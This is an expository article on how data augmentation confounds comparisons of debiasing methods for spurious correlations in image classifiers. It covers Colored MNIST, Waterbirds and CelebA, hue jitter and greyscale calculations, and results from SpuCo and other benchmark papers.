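# Data augmentation as a confound in evaluating debiasing methods for spurious correlations

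## Spurious correlations, debiasing methods and data augmentation

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but is not part of what the label means, so it can weaken or reverse in new data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a real case, in which networks learned to detect pneumonia partly from the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-ray scans.

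Researchers have proposed many training procedures to keep models from relying on spurious correlations, and they compare these procedures on benchmarks where the correlation holds in the training data but not in the test data. They also train most image classifiers on randomly altered copies of the images, a practice known as data augmentation. Some alterations happen to remove the misleading pattern. If researchers introduce a new procedure and a new set of alterations together, a better test score could come from either.

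The *cue* is the attribute, such as the pasture, that predicts the label in training but is not part of the label's meaning. The *core feature* is the attribute that defines the label, here the animal's body. *Standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model that minimises the average loss over the training set, with no debiasing step. The average loss does not distinguish the cue from the core feature, so a network can lower it by using either.

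### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built the Colored MNIST benchmark so that colour, the spurious cue, would predict the label better than digit shape in training. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and gave each image a preliminary label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped that label with probability 25% to get the final label, and all accuracies refer to this final label. Last, they coloured each image red or green. Colour matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0) in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set.

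A classifier that uses only colour is right exactly when colour and label agree, which is 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) confirms that the two sets are equal in size, so the classifier's average training accuracy is 85%. At test it scores 10%, far worse than chance. A classifier that perfectly reads every digit's shape recovers the preliminary label, which matches the final label 75% of the time. The noise rate is the same in all the sets, so this classifier scores about 75% both in training and at test.

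Standard training thus favours colour, which is ten points more accurate than shape on the training set. Combining the two attributes doesn't change this. When they disagree on a training image, the odds that colour is right are about 1.9 to 1 (0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75), so the best rule still follows colour every time.

The measured result is close to this, with standard training averaging 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test over ten runs. No general rule about colour and shape can beat 85% on the training sets, so the network must also have memorised some individual noisy images. It must also have given some test images a different label from the one their colour suggests, though doing so for fewer than one in ten would be enough to raise accuracy from 10% to 17%.

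A *group* is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the cue. Colored MNIST has four groups. The colour-follower gets everything right in the two groups where colour agrees with the label and everything wrong in the other two, so its average accuracy is just the share of test examples in the first two groups. *Worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, does not depend on the groups' proportions. It is 0% for the colour-follower and about 75% for the shape-follower.

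### Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour

Two photographic benchmarks come from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). To make Waterbirds, they cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the cue is the background, which is water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

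The CelebA task uses photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the cue is gender. This correlation occurs naturally in the photographs. In the training set, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, and 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men.

With groups this small, a classifier can fail on one of them and still look excellent on average. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way and measured average accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, against worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 41.1%. (Their averages weight each group by its share of the training data.)

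### Debiasing methods and group labels

A *debiasing method* is a training or retraining procedure meant to reduce a classifier's reliance on a cue. Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to test one such method, Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between the two training sets. Comparisons on Waterbirds and CelebA often include several other methods, which differ considerably in how much information about the groups they require.

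- **Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss, by raising the weight of whichever groups currently have high loss. It needs a group label for every training example.
- **Just Train Twice** (JTT), from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trains a standard model for a limited time, collects the training examples that it misclassifies, and trains a second model on data that repeat those examples many times. It needs no group labels on the training data, only on a smaller validation set for tuning.
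- **Group balancing** either discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, or samples the data so that each batch contains the groups in equal proportion on average. Both versions, which Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested as simple baselines, need group labels on the training data; on Waterbirds the discarding version keeps just 224 images.
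- **Last-layer retraining**, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a standard model, throws away its final layer and fits a new one on a small set in which all groups are equally large. It needs group labels for that small set only.

Even methods that don't use group labels in training depend on them for tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points for standard training and 19.7 points for JTT across four benchmarks.

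DFR can only work if the network's internal features already contain the core feature. *Decodability* measures how accurately a separate classifier can recover an attribute from the inputs or from a model's internal features. Kirichenko and colleagues measured it on images where the cue was an easy digit (0 or 1) in the top half and the core feature was a harder digit (7 or 9) in the bottom half. When the two matched perfectly in training, the network scored 0% on its worst group. But a simple classifier fitted to its internal features recovered the lower digit with about 99% accuracy, which shows that a model can represent an attribute without using it in its predictions.

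### Augmentation pipelines

An *augmentation pipeline* is the full list of transforms that a training script applies to its inputs, with their strengths and probabilities. Each time the script draws an image, it transforms it randomly and keeps the label, so the network seldom trains on the same pixels twice. Practitioners do this mainly to make better use of a limited dataset. A mirrored photo of a bird still shows the same bird, and a network that trains on both versions has less opportunity to memorise individual pictures and usually does better on new ones.

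Kirichenko and colleagues used a typical short augmentation pipeline for the base models in their Waterbirds and CelebA comparisons. It takes a random crop covering 70% to 100% of the image, varies the crop's proportions somewhat, resizes it and mirrors some of the images. They did not design these steps to reduce reliance on backgrounds, and a crop that large will usually still show water or forest around the bird.

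That makes their pipeline close to a *cue-preserving* one, which varies the input but leaves the cue as recoverable as before. A *cue-removing* pipeline changes the input so that no classifier can recover the cue from it. The clearest example is converting every Colored MNIST image to greyscale. Whether a pipeline removes the cue also depends on the benchmark. In Waterbirds, a lake behind a duck is still easy to recognise in greyscale. In CelebA, greyscale conversion would mostly damage the core feature, which is hair colour.

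### The confound

Suppose a team trains a new debiasing method with a pipeline that includes greyscale conversion, and compares it on Colored MNIST with standard training on the coloured images. Because both the method and the pipeline differ, the comparison can't show which one caused an improvement. Results from Arjovsky and colleagues suggest how misleading this could be. Standard training, without any debiasing method, scored 17.1% at test on coloured images and 73.0% on greyscale ones. They avoided the confound by labelling the greyscale model an oracle and listing it separately from IRM, which scored 66.9% on coloured images. On a different coloured version of MNIST, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than standard training, while a greyscale baseline "worked perfectly".

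As an illustration, let the imaginary team's method reach 74% on greyscale images. Against the coloured baseline its gain is about 57 points. Against standard training on greyscale images it is one point. Write A(method, pipeline) for test accuracy, M for the new method, and "old" and "new" for the two pipelines. Then the gain that the team reports splits in two:

A(M, new) − A(ERM, old) = [A(ERM, new) − A(ERM, old)] + [A(M, new) − A(ERM, new)]

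The first bracket is the pipeline's effect on standard training, and the second is what the method adds to that. Separating them requires one more run to measure A(ERM, new). Without it, a team knows only the sum and is likely to credit all of it to the method. This run should be a *matched baseline*, meaning standard training with the same pipeline, starting weights, tuning budget and model selection as the debiasing method.

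The confound can also hide a method that works. If the method and the baseline both train with a pipeline that removes the cue, the method has nothing left to act on, and a gain near zero is weak evidence of how it would perform with the cue present. The *interaction* is the amount by which a method's gain changes when the pipeline changes. Similar interactions with other training settings can be very large. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group under ordinary regularisation (the penalty that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely). Under a much stronger penalty, Group DRO scored 86.7% and standard training 37.8%. Changing the penalty, which is not part of Group DRO's objective, raised the method's gain from zero to 48.9 points.

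Some published comparisons set models trained with augmentation against models trained without it. Sagawa and colleagues trained their image models without augmentation. Liu and colleagues also used none on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the earlier Group DRO scores they copied matched their own setup in this respect. Kirichenko and colleagues report 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for DFR, whose base model was trained with crops and flips. They report 91.4% for Group DRO, the same score that Sagawa and colleagues obtained without augmentation. There is no particular reason to think that crops and flips produced the 1.5-point difference, but the comparison cannot rule it out.

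The better evidence for DFR is its improvement over its own base model, from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Augmentation cannot explain those gains, because both models use features from the same trained network. However, the comparison is not fully matched, because DFR used group-labelled validation images for fitting and tuning, and the base model used none.

Unmatched tuning can distort a comparison as much as an unmatched augmentation pipeline. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for standard training on Waterbirds after a search over settings. Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5%, almost the same as the 85.6% that JTT scored in their experiments. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and describe no augmentation pipeline, so the 22-point difference between the two standard-training baselines is not evidence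 about augmentation. But that difference is larger than the 18 points that DFR gained over its base model on the same benchmark, which is a good reason to distrust any gain measured against a baseline from another paper.

No study appears to have compared several debiasing methods with standard training on several benchmarks, using both cue-removing and cue-preserving pipelines. Estimates of the confound's size in practice must therefore combine evidence from benchmark papers, ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) and controlled cases like the greyscale digits.

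## How an augmentation removes a cue, and when it only weakens it

### The greyscale control

The cleanest measured case of cue removal is the greyscale model that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST. Over ten runs, it averaged 73.5% accuracy on the training sets, about 14 points less than standard training on coloured images. Its test accuracy was 73.0%, two points below the 75% achievable from shape alone.

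The two greyscale scores are almost equal, which is good evidence that the colour was gone. A model that still detected and used colour would have done much worse at test than in training.

Arjovsky and colleagues called the greyscale model an oracle because it ignores colour "by construction". The experimenters knew that colour was the cue and removed it by hand, whereas IRM has to identify the cue from differences between the training sets. In the dialogue that closes their paper, they contrast IRM, which is meant to discover unknown invariances, with data augmentation, which enforces known ones. The greyscale score is therefore a reference point for how well a model can do without colour. A team that puts greyscale conversion into its pipeline builds the same knowledge into its model, whether or not it meant to.

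Greyscale conversion removes colour whether colour is a spurious cue or a core feature, so anyone using it has to know which one it is. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of Colored MNIST in which colour has the stable relationship with the label and the digit does not, so greyscale would remove the wrong attribute. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) measured the damage on a 30-class task in which the network must name both the digit and its colour. An ordinary network scored 71.6% on the coloured images and 24.2% on greyscale ones.

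### The condition for removal

A transform removes a cue if the transformed image carries no information about the cue beyond what the core feature already gives. Write C for the cue, S for the core feature and X′ for the transformed image. The condition is then

P(C | X′) = P(C | S)

The comparison is with P(C | S) rather than 50% because the cue and the core feature are correlated in the training data. On Colored MNIST, shape and colour agree when both match the label or neither does, which happens in 67.5% of training images (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15). Someone who sees only a greyscale digit can therefore guess its original colour correctly 67.5% of the time. A separate classifier that recovers colour from transformed training images with that accuracy may be using only shape.

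Even greyscale conversion can fail this condition. A common formula weights the channels by how bright they look to people, at about 0.30 for red, 0.59 for green and 0.11 for blue. This makes pure green digits about twice as bright as pure red ones, so a network could use brightness in place of colour. Weighting the channels equally avoids this.

A pipeline can meet the condition by giving every image the same value of the cue, as greyscale conversion does, or by drawing a new value at random, regardless of the old one. A model trained only on grey images needs grey images at test too, because it has never processed coloured ones. If the model has instead trained on digits of every colour, it can take the test images unchanged, since red and green digits were among its training images.

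### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) explains the random version in causal terms. Suppose the country where someone takes a photograph influences both which animal appears and what the landscape looks like. Animal and landscape are then correlated, although neither causes the other. An experimenter could break the correlation by intervening, for example by moving a cow to a desert and photographing it there, but this is rarely practical. Randomly changing the landscape's colours in existing photographs may have a similar effect on the training data.

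For this to work, changing the finished image must give the same result as changing the cue before the image was made. Ilse and colleagues call this intervention-augmentation equivariance. If f is the process that turns a cue C and a core feature S into an image, they require

aug(f(C, S)) = f(do(C), S)

where aug is the random transform and do(C) replaces the cue with a random value. S is the same on both sides, so the transform must leave the core feature alone. Rotating the hue of a coloured digit passes, because the result is exactly the image that someone would have got by colouring the digit differently in the first place. Mirroring a photograph of a cow in a pasture does nothing to the pasture's colour, and so simulates no intervention on it.

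*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear models. An augmentation that leaves the true outcome unchanged can act as an intervention on the input. It reduces the bias from a hidden common cause when it perturbs the input along the spurious features.

Real pipelines rarely perturb all of the cue and none of the core feature. Ilse and colleagues tested intermediate cases using simulated data with five cue variables and five core variables. Adding strong random noise to all five cue variables made a linear regression as accurate as one that used only the core variables. Adding noise to at least three cue variables still beat training without augmentation, even when some core variables got noise as well. This suggests that a transform can be worth using even if it partly damages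 the core feature.

#### Choosing transforms with domain labels

Ilse and colleagues also propose a procedure for choosing transforms. It requires training data from several known sources, or domains, such as the two training sets of Colored MNIST. For each transform on a list of ten, they train a classifier to predict which domain an image came from, applying the transform to its training images. They then measure its accuracy on held-out images, averaged over five runs. The procedure selects the transform with the lowest domain accuracy, along with any others within its standard error. The idea is that a transform that makes the domain hard to recognise has probably destroyed the features the domain influences.

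This works well on Rotated MNIST, where the domains are digits turned by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90° and each experiment holds one angle back for testing. Rotation lowered domain accuracy to 64.7% on average, and no other transform got it below 88%. Wider rotations lowered it more. With 0° held back, domain accuracy was 92.6% with random rotations of up to 15° either way, 69.8% with up to 90° either way, and 51.7% with rotations through the full circle.

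The domain classifier's 51.7% accuracy is still well above the 33% expected from guessing among three equally large domains. Some of the excess probably comes from the digits, because Ilse and colleagues deliberately made each digit's frequency vary between domains. But given the range they used, knowing the digit would raise accuracy only to about 39%, so the classifier must also have relied on other traces of the domain. Standard training with full-circle rotations nevertheless averaged 95.9% accuracy on the held-out angles, against 85.7% without augmentation and 88.3% for the better of two debiasing methods they tried.

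On Colored MNIST the procedure selected hue changes and translation (shifting the digit within the frame). Standard training with both scored 72.1% in training and 74.1% at test. IRM scored only 66.9% at test and Risk Extrapolation (REx), another debiasing method, 68.7%, even though Ilse and colleagues point out that both had the advantage of being tuned on the test domain. The hue transform could turn the colour by up to half the hue circle in either direction, which makes every hue equally likely whatever the original colour. It therefore meets the condition for removal, and test accuracy is within a point of the 75% ceiling.

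The selection itself is much less convincing on this benchmark. All ten transforms gave domain accuracies between 50.0% and 50.4%, because the two training sets contain the same digits and the same two colours in about the same proportions. They differ only in how often colour matches the label, so the only clue to an image's domain is whether its colour agrees with its shape, which happens in 65% of images in one set and 70% in the other. Even without augmentation, a perfect domain classifier would score 52.5%.

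Hue changes and translation were selected by tiny margins, and rotation missed selection by roughly a thousandth of a percentage point. Translation doesn't alter colour, and may have scored well because it made the digit's shape harder to read. Low domain accuracy doesn't show whether a transform hides the cue or the core feature. The full-circle hue change is a good transform for Colored MNIST, but the domain classifier results provide very little evidence of that.

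Using every transform on the list instead can reduce accuracy. When Ilse and colleagues applied all ten together, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 65.4% on Colored MNIST and from 95.9% to 70.5% on Rotated MNIST. They suggest that some combinations of transforms destroy the core feature.

Their results on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, show that augmentation can raise a robustness score considerably without hiding which domain an image came from. None of the ten transforms brought the accuracy of predicting the domain below 96%. The procedure selected changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and standard training with these four averaged 74.9% on the held-out style, compared with 67.1% without them. Most of that gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. These results don't prove that colour itself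 stayed recoverable, because a classifier can tell a sketch from a photograph by much more than colour.

### How much hue jitter is enough

Hue is usually represented as a position on a circle. Lengyel and colleagues explain that a hue shift adds a fixed amount to that position and wraps around at the end. If hue is measured as a fraction of the circle, pure red is at 0 and pure green is at 1/3. In a version of Colored MNIST with three colour channels, a jitter of strength h shifts each training image's hue by a random amount drawn uniformly between −h and +h. The test images are left unjittered, as is usual.

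The following illustrative calculation assumes that red and green are equally common. It describes an optimal classifier rather than a trained network. An optimal classifier makes the best possible prediction for every image in the jittered training distribution.

At h = 0.1, red digits end up with hues between −0.1 and 0.1, and green digits with hues between about 0.23 and 0.43. The images look more varied, but the jitter doesn't remove the color cue, because the ranges don't overlap and anyone can still tell which digits started out red.

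At h = 0.3, red covers −0.3 to 0.3 and green covers about 0.03 to 0.63. The overlap, from 0.03 to 0.3, is 44% of each range. A hue in the overlap is equally likely to come from either colour, whereas a hue outside it identifies the original colour. The best guess at the original colour is therefore right 78% of the time (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.5). Predictions of the label from hue alone are right 69% of the time (0.56 × 0.85 + 0.44 × 0.5), which is worse than the 75% from shape.

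The classifier can use shape for some images and colour for others. It does best to use shape when a digit's hue could have come from either original colour, and to use colour otherwise, because colour is then still right 85% of the time and outweighs shape when the two disagree. The test images are not jittered, so a red digit has hue 0, which is outside the range of jittered green digits, and a green digit has hue 1/3, which is outside the range of jittered red ones. The best classifier therefore follows colour on every test image, and its test accuracy is 10%, the same as without jitter.

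This changes at h = 1/3, where green's range first reaches 0 and red's first reaches 1/3. For h at or above 1/3, either colour could have produced the hue of an unjittered test image with equal probability, so the best classifier relies on shape instead.

| Jitter strength h | Original colour recovered from hue | Label predicted from hue alone | Best classifier on jittered training images | Same classifier on unjittered test images |
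|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 79% | 83% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 69% | 81% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 59% | 78% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Colour becomes steadily harder to recover as h rises, but test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75% at a single value of h. At h = 0.4 the pipeline isn't strictly cue-removing, since some jittered hues still reveal the original colour, but the test images don't have those hues. An average measure of how well colour can be recovered from augmented training images is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on this test set, which depends more on the hues of the test images.

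Jittering the test images would raise the classifier's accuracy at h = 0.3 from 10% to about 39%, because 44% of the images would then fall in the overlap, where the classifier uses shape.

A trained network is unlikely to show such a sharp jump. It learns a fairly smooth function from a limited number of images, so what it learns at one hue affects its predictions at neighbouring hues. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, Lengyel and colleagues found that shifting the hue of test images drastically reduced an ordinary network's accuracy, while training with colour augmentation made accuracy stable across hues. However, they were testing robustness to unfamiliar colours, and a flower's colour is often a legitimate clue to its species. Their result therefore does not show how much jitter would stop a network from relying on a spurious colour cue.

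### Why occasional greyscale leaves colour usable

Many pipelines convert images to greyscale only some of the time. Suppose the probability is 0.1 and the conversion treats red and green equally. On the 10% of training images that are grey, the optimal classifier uses shape and is right 75% of the time. On the other 90%, the colours are intact and predict the label as well as before, so it uses colour and is right 85% of the time. Its overall training accuracy is 84%.

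The test images are all coloured, so the classifier follows colour on every one and scores 10%, the same as it would without greyscale augmentation. Raising the greyscale probability, even to 0.9, wouldn't change the score, because the relationship between colour and label stays the same among the images that remain coloured. The training distribution contains no coloured images only when the probability is 1.

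Suppose the team now converts every test image to greyscale as well. The same classifier, with no further training, uses shape on all of them and scores 75%. Converting the test images removes the cue, and the classifier has learned to work without it from the occasional grey images in training. Two papers could therefore both report "random greyscale with probability 0.1" and get test accuracies 65 points apart, depending on whether the evaluation script also converts the test images. A description of the pipeline therefore needs to include how test images are processed.

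This derivation also assumes an optimal classifier and supervised training, where the label determines which features are useful. It doesn't apply to self-supervised training, in which a network first learns features from unlabelled images. A common method trains the network to produce similar features for two differently altered copies of the same image. If one copy is grey and the other is coloured, encoding colour makes their features less similar, so even occasional greyscale discourages the network from encoding colour at all.

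*Planckian Jitter* (2022) reports results that fit this account. It trained networks with a standard set of colour changes, with and without random greyscale, and then fitted a simple classifier to their features. Dropping greyscale raised accuracy on flower species, for which colour is useful, from 30.0% to 37.0%. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs of everyday objects and animals, from 59.9% to 42.0%. A debiasing method that starts from self-supervised features may therefore inherit a reduced sensitivity to colour from augmentation that someone else applied during pretraining.

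### Making a cue harder to learn

An optimal classifier uses any information that helps, however hard it is to extract. But networks learn gradually and tend to pick up some features long before others. An augmentation can therefore change what a network learns even when it leaves the cue fully recoverable.

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) develop this idea in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its loss fastest. A feature that is strong and common across the training images contributes a lot to each adjustment, so the network learns it early. Once the network classifies an image correctly with some confidence, that image contributes little to further adjustments. The network may then never learn a slower feature, because it already fits the images from which it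 would have learned that feature.

Their example is a network that learns to detect cows by looking for grass and memorises the few cows that stand elsewhere. Converting the photographs to black and white and blurring them would weaken the fine texture of the grass much more than the outline of the cow. The grass would still be there, but the network would learn it more slowly, and the cow's shape would be more likely to become the dominant feature.

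Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for a small two-layer network and synthetic data in which the core feature has one common form and several rare ones. Without augmentation, the network learns the common form and fits the remaining images by memorising their noise. It then misclassifies close to half of the test images that contain a rare form. If an augmentation makes all the forms equally common, the network learns every form before it starts memorising noise, and its test error is close to zero.

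The theorem covers noise that is different in every image. The argument for a spurious feature that many images share is informal. Early in training, the network's response to the feature grows in proportion to the difference in how often it appears in the two classes. If augmentation shrinks that difference or makes the feature less consistent, the network should take longer to learn it.

#### The cat-and-dog experiment

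They tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. They generated one row of random pixel values and added it to some of the training images, always in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. The added values were the same for both classes, so only the row's position could reveal the label. They varied the share of images that contained the row, and compared three ways of preparing the training images:

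- **No augmentation:** they cropped every image to its central 28 × 28 pixels.
- **Random crop:** they took a 28 × 28 crop from a random position each time, which moved the added row and everything else in the image.
- **Random row position:** they moved only the added row, by up to two pixels up or down, and then took the central crop.

The random row position is the most informative condition. A random crop can improve a classifier for reasons unrelated to the cue, because it also shows the network cats and dogs in slightly different places. Moving only the row leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so any change in test accuracy must come from the cue.

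Shen and colleagues repeated this for three pairs of starting positions. When the row started at position 15 for cats and 16 for dogs, moving it could put each class's row in five places, four of which were shared, so position alone would identify the class only 60% of the time. As expected, test accuracy with either augmentation stayed about the same for almost any share of images containing the row.

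The other two pairs were 9 and 22, and 12 and 19. A two-pixel shift is far too small to mix these classes. The row's position still identifies the class every time the row appears, so an optimal classifier would have no reason to rely on it less. Yet both augmentations improved test accuracy over the unaugmented network, including the one that changed only the row's position. Random cropping sometimes improved it more, which Shen and colleagues attribute to its effect on the image's other features.

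This is direct evidence that augmentation can weaken a network's dependence on a cue without removing any information about it. A pipeline that preserves a cue may therefore still reduce how much a network relies on it. Hue jitter at h = 0.1, for example, leaves red and green perfectly distinguishable, but it replaces two exact colours with two ranges of colours, which a network might learn more slowly. Finding out whether this happens on Colored MNIST would require an experiment, because the calculation for an optimal classifier doesn't cover how quickly a network learns.

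The test images contained no added row, so test accuracy measured only how well the networks recognised cats and dogs without the cue. Colored MNIST is a harder test, in which the cue is present and usually points to the wrong label. A network could classify images well without the row and still call a cat a dog when the row appears in the lower half of the image. The improvement that Shen and colleagues found may therefore be larger or smaller on a benchmark that reverses the cue.

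## How much augmentation changes the score of standard training

Converting the Colored MNIST digits to greyscale raised the test accuracy of standard training by about 56 points. Few augmentation pipelines include such a drastic change, and their effects on photographic benchmarks are smaller and less consistent. Some of the improvement is also unrelated to the spurious cue. Reducing memorisation of individual images can raise accuracy in every group, whereas reducing reliance on the cue should raise it mainly in the groups where the cue points to the wrong label.

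### Crops and flips on Waterbirds

Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, present SpuCo, a software package that reimplements many debiasing methods. They ran each method three times on Waterbirds, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then repeated the comparison from random weights. Their worst-group accuracies include these:

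| Training procedure | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.7% | 12.8% |
| Standard training with augmentation, no early stopping | 74.9% | 10.3% |
| Standard training, apparently with augmentation and early stopping | 80.1% | 23.5% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 15.7% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 50.7% |
| Group balancing, two versions | 88.1% and 87.5% | 50.6% and 50.8% |

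Early stopping means using the version of the network that performed best on validation data during training. Joshi and colleagues measured performance by worst-group accuracy, so their early stopping required group labels for the validation images.

It is unclear whether the 65.7% network was also trained with early stopping. If it was, augmentation added 14.4 points, the difference between 65.7% and 80.1%. If it wasn't, augmentation added 9.2 points and early stopping another 5.2. Either way, one of the four combinations of augmentation and early stopping is missing, so the results can't show whether the two effects are additive.

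JTT scores 17.4 points higher than standard training in the first row, but only 3.0 points higher than standard training in the third. The smaller gap is less than the standard deviation of JTT's runs, which was 3.5 points. Joshi and colleagues reasonably conclude that earlier papers underestimated standard training because they used neither augmentation nor early stopping.

But three points isn't a fair estimate of what JTT adds, because JTT apparently trained without the augmentation. In the earlier notation, the comparison is A(JTT, old) − A(ERM, new), whereas the matched gain is A(JTT, new) − A(ERM, new). If augmentation helped JTT as much as it helped standard training, most of JTT's advantage would return. A table like this one, which doesn't test every method with every pipeline, can show that a baseline was too weak, but not how much of the method's gain would remain under a stronger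 pipeline.

Group balancing is the only debiasing method with two rows. Their scores are 0.6 points apart, and they appear to differ in whether they used augmentation. If they do, group balancing beats standard training by about 22 points without augmentation and about 8 points with it. Augmentation would then shrink the advantage by about 14 points, although early stopping may account for some of that change. A plausible explanation is that balanced batches already stop the background from predicting the label, so augmentation helps less.

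#### Which transforms produced the gain

Joshi and colleagues don't name their transforms, but the transforms were probably the same random crops and flips, which leave most of the background visible. They list their 74.9% result next to an identical published score, which matches the one Kirichenko and colleagues reported for DFR's base model. They also copied that paper's training settings for their own DFR runs. The 74.9% run may also have differed from the 65.7% run in other ways, because the settings for DFR's base model include a different training length and a stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

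Crops and flips are unlikely to have raised the score by hiding the background. They may have made the 56 training images of waterbirds on land harder to memorise, so that the network had to learn something about the birds to classify them. Comparing groups doesn't show whether this happened, because average accuracy was already 97.3% without augmentation. The large groups had almost no room to improve, so even a general reduction in memorisation would have raised accuracy mainly in the small ones.

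The results from random weights suggest that this benefit depends on pretraining. Augmentation without early stopping left worst-group accuracy at about 10%. In the third row, worst-group accuracy rose to 23.5%, but average accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.2%. No debiasing method did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the small training set and the difficulty of telling the birds apart, and augmentation can't do much for a network that has too little data to learn the core feature.

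#### A comparison with the same pipeline on both sides

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) also trained standard networks on Waterbirds with crops and flips. Their worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, six points below the SpuCo result with augmentation and only three above the one without. The learning rate was three times as high as SpuCo's, so comparing these results doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, but they do show that a paper can use crops and flips and still have a weak baseline.

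Group DRO scored 90.7% with the same transforms. On CelebA, it scored 90.6%, compared with 44.0% for standard training. Augmentation can't explain these differences, because both methods used the same pipeline.

However, Izmailov and colleagues also used worst-group validation accuracy to choose settings for Group DRO and to stop it early, and did neither for standard training. Without early stopping, Group DRO scored 68.5% on Waterbirds, no better than standard training, and 66.3% on CelebA.

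### Gains that reach every group

Joshi and colleagues also introduced SpuCoAnimals, a larger benchmark of ImageNet photographs with four classes. Waterbirds usually appear against water, landbirds against land, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,000 training images with its usual background and 500 with the other. The networks started from random weights.

Augmentation raised the worst-group accuracy of group balancing from 41.1% to 49.1%, the best result of any method in the comparison. Average accuracy rose more, from 49.9% to 59.9%. The gains look like general regularisation. With balanced batches, the background no longer predicts the label within each kind of animal, but each image from a small group appears about 20 times as often as one from a large group. The model can easily memorise these repeated images unless augmentation varies them.

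The eight-point gain is larger than the 4.4-point difference between unaugmented group balancing and Group DRO, which scored 36.7%. The ranking of the two methods could therefore reverse if only one used augmentation. Standard training has only one score, 9.5%, so the experiment can't show how much augmentation would have helped without group balancing.

#### RandAugment on seven datasets

A more recent benchmark supports the view that augmentation often helps everyone a little. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared standard training with bias-mitigation methods on seven datasets. Most of the datasets contain photographs of people or skin lesions, and one is Waterbirds. They tuned every method, including standard training, separately on each dataset and averaged the results over five runs. One of the methods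 they compared with standard training was RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen transforms such as rotations and contrast changes.

They conclude that many specialised methods don't reliably outperform well-tuned standard training, and that augmentation consistently improves parity between groups without reducing accuracy. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. RandAugment raised the overall score on all seven datasets, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. It raised the worse-off group's score on six, by at most 1.8 points, and left it unchanged on the seventh. But the gap between the groups widened on five of the seven datasets.

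Both groups usually improved, but the better-off group often improved more. Tan and colleagues still place RandAugment in their "optimal" category on every dataset, because a method qualifies if both groups do better than under the baseline, and a smaller gap between the groups is preferred but not required. When selecting models, they also look first for ones that beat the baseline in both groups on validation data. They don't do a similar search when choosing the baseline itself, so an improvement of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence.

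Other measures of parity gave mixed results. On Waterbirds, the most informative is equalised odds, which compares the groups' error rates separately for each true label. On a scale where higher scores mean more equal treatment, standard training scored 66.5, RandAugment 69.0, MixUp (which blends pairs of images and their labels) 81.4, resampling 90.9 and DFR 97.8. RandAugment thus did little about the one cue that researchers had deliberately built into the data, while the debiasing methods resampling and DFR did a great deal.

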